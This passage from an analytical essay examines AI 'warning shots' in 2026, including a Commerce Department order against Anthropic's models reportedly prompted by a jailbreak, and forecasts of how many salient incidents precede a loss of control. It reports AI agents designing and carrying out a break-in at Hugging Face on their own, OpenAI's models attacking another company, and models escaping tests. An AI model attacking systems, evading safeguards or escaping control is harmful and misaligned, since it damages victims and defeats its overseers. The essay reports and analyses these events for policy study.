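In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC sees attacks that the public doesn't, so its forecast deserves more weight than that of a market with five traders. But the agency also wanted organisations to spend more on security, and a warning with a short deadline is more likely to persuade them.

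### The June order against Anthropic

The US government took one of its most forceful actions against AI models in 2026 without any public disaster. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied anywhere in the world, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

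The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* traces it to a reported jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). The OECD monitor's entry, *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons*, connects the order with a speech by CIA director John Ratcliffe. The monitor classed the episode as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm.

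The controls lasted less than three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and access returned the next day. In July, bettors on Polymarket put the chance that the government would remove another major model in 2026 at 44%, according to Orrery's *The market moved*, though they had traded only about $5,500.

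The arrival model leaves out interventions like this. It assumes that governments respond only to salient events, but officials also see test results, intelligence and company reports that the public doesn't. If they are willing to act on these, a low chance of a timely public warning is less alarming. The Zero Energy results also prompted an official response, though a smaller one. On the day AISI published them, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations that AI progress had changed the risks they faced, although no company had been attacked.

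However, the June order is weak evidence that officials would act early against a loss of control. It was about who could use the models, and it treated foreigners as the threat. A month later, OpenAI's models attacked another company, and the government didn't force OpenAI to withdraw anything. A secret order also does little to prepare the public for stricter measures, because people can't judge a danger they haven't been told about.

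### Whether "first" still makes sense

As of December 2026, which incident counts as the first warning shot depends partly on how the term is defined. If any worrying incident counts, the first came years ago, and Microsoft's Sydney chatbot in 2023 is a reasonable candidate. If the incident has to change the minds of most sceptics in government and AI research, none has happened yet. If it has to make many people take a larger danger seriously, the Hugging Face break-in has the best claim.

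Platformer called the break-in the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out an attack like this by themselves. But models had escaped tests before, and the first event people notice may not be the first of its kind.

It may be more useful to ask how many salient events will happen before the danger arrives. In the invented example, the chance of at least one is 46%, of at least two 21%, and of at least three about 10%, because after each event the next has the same 46% chance of coming before the danger. If Kokotajlo is right that it takes a series of incidents to change most people's minds, that is unlikely to happen in time in this example.

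Those figures assume that one event doesn't affect how people react to the next. The first salient event might instead double the share of later events that become salient, because reporters would know what to look for and politicians would already have drafted bills. The chance of at least two salient events would then rise from 21% to 29%. If people got used to escaped agents and the share halved, the chance would fall to about 14%.
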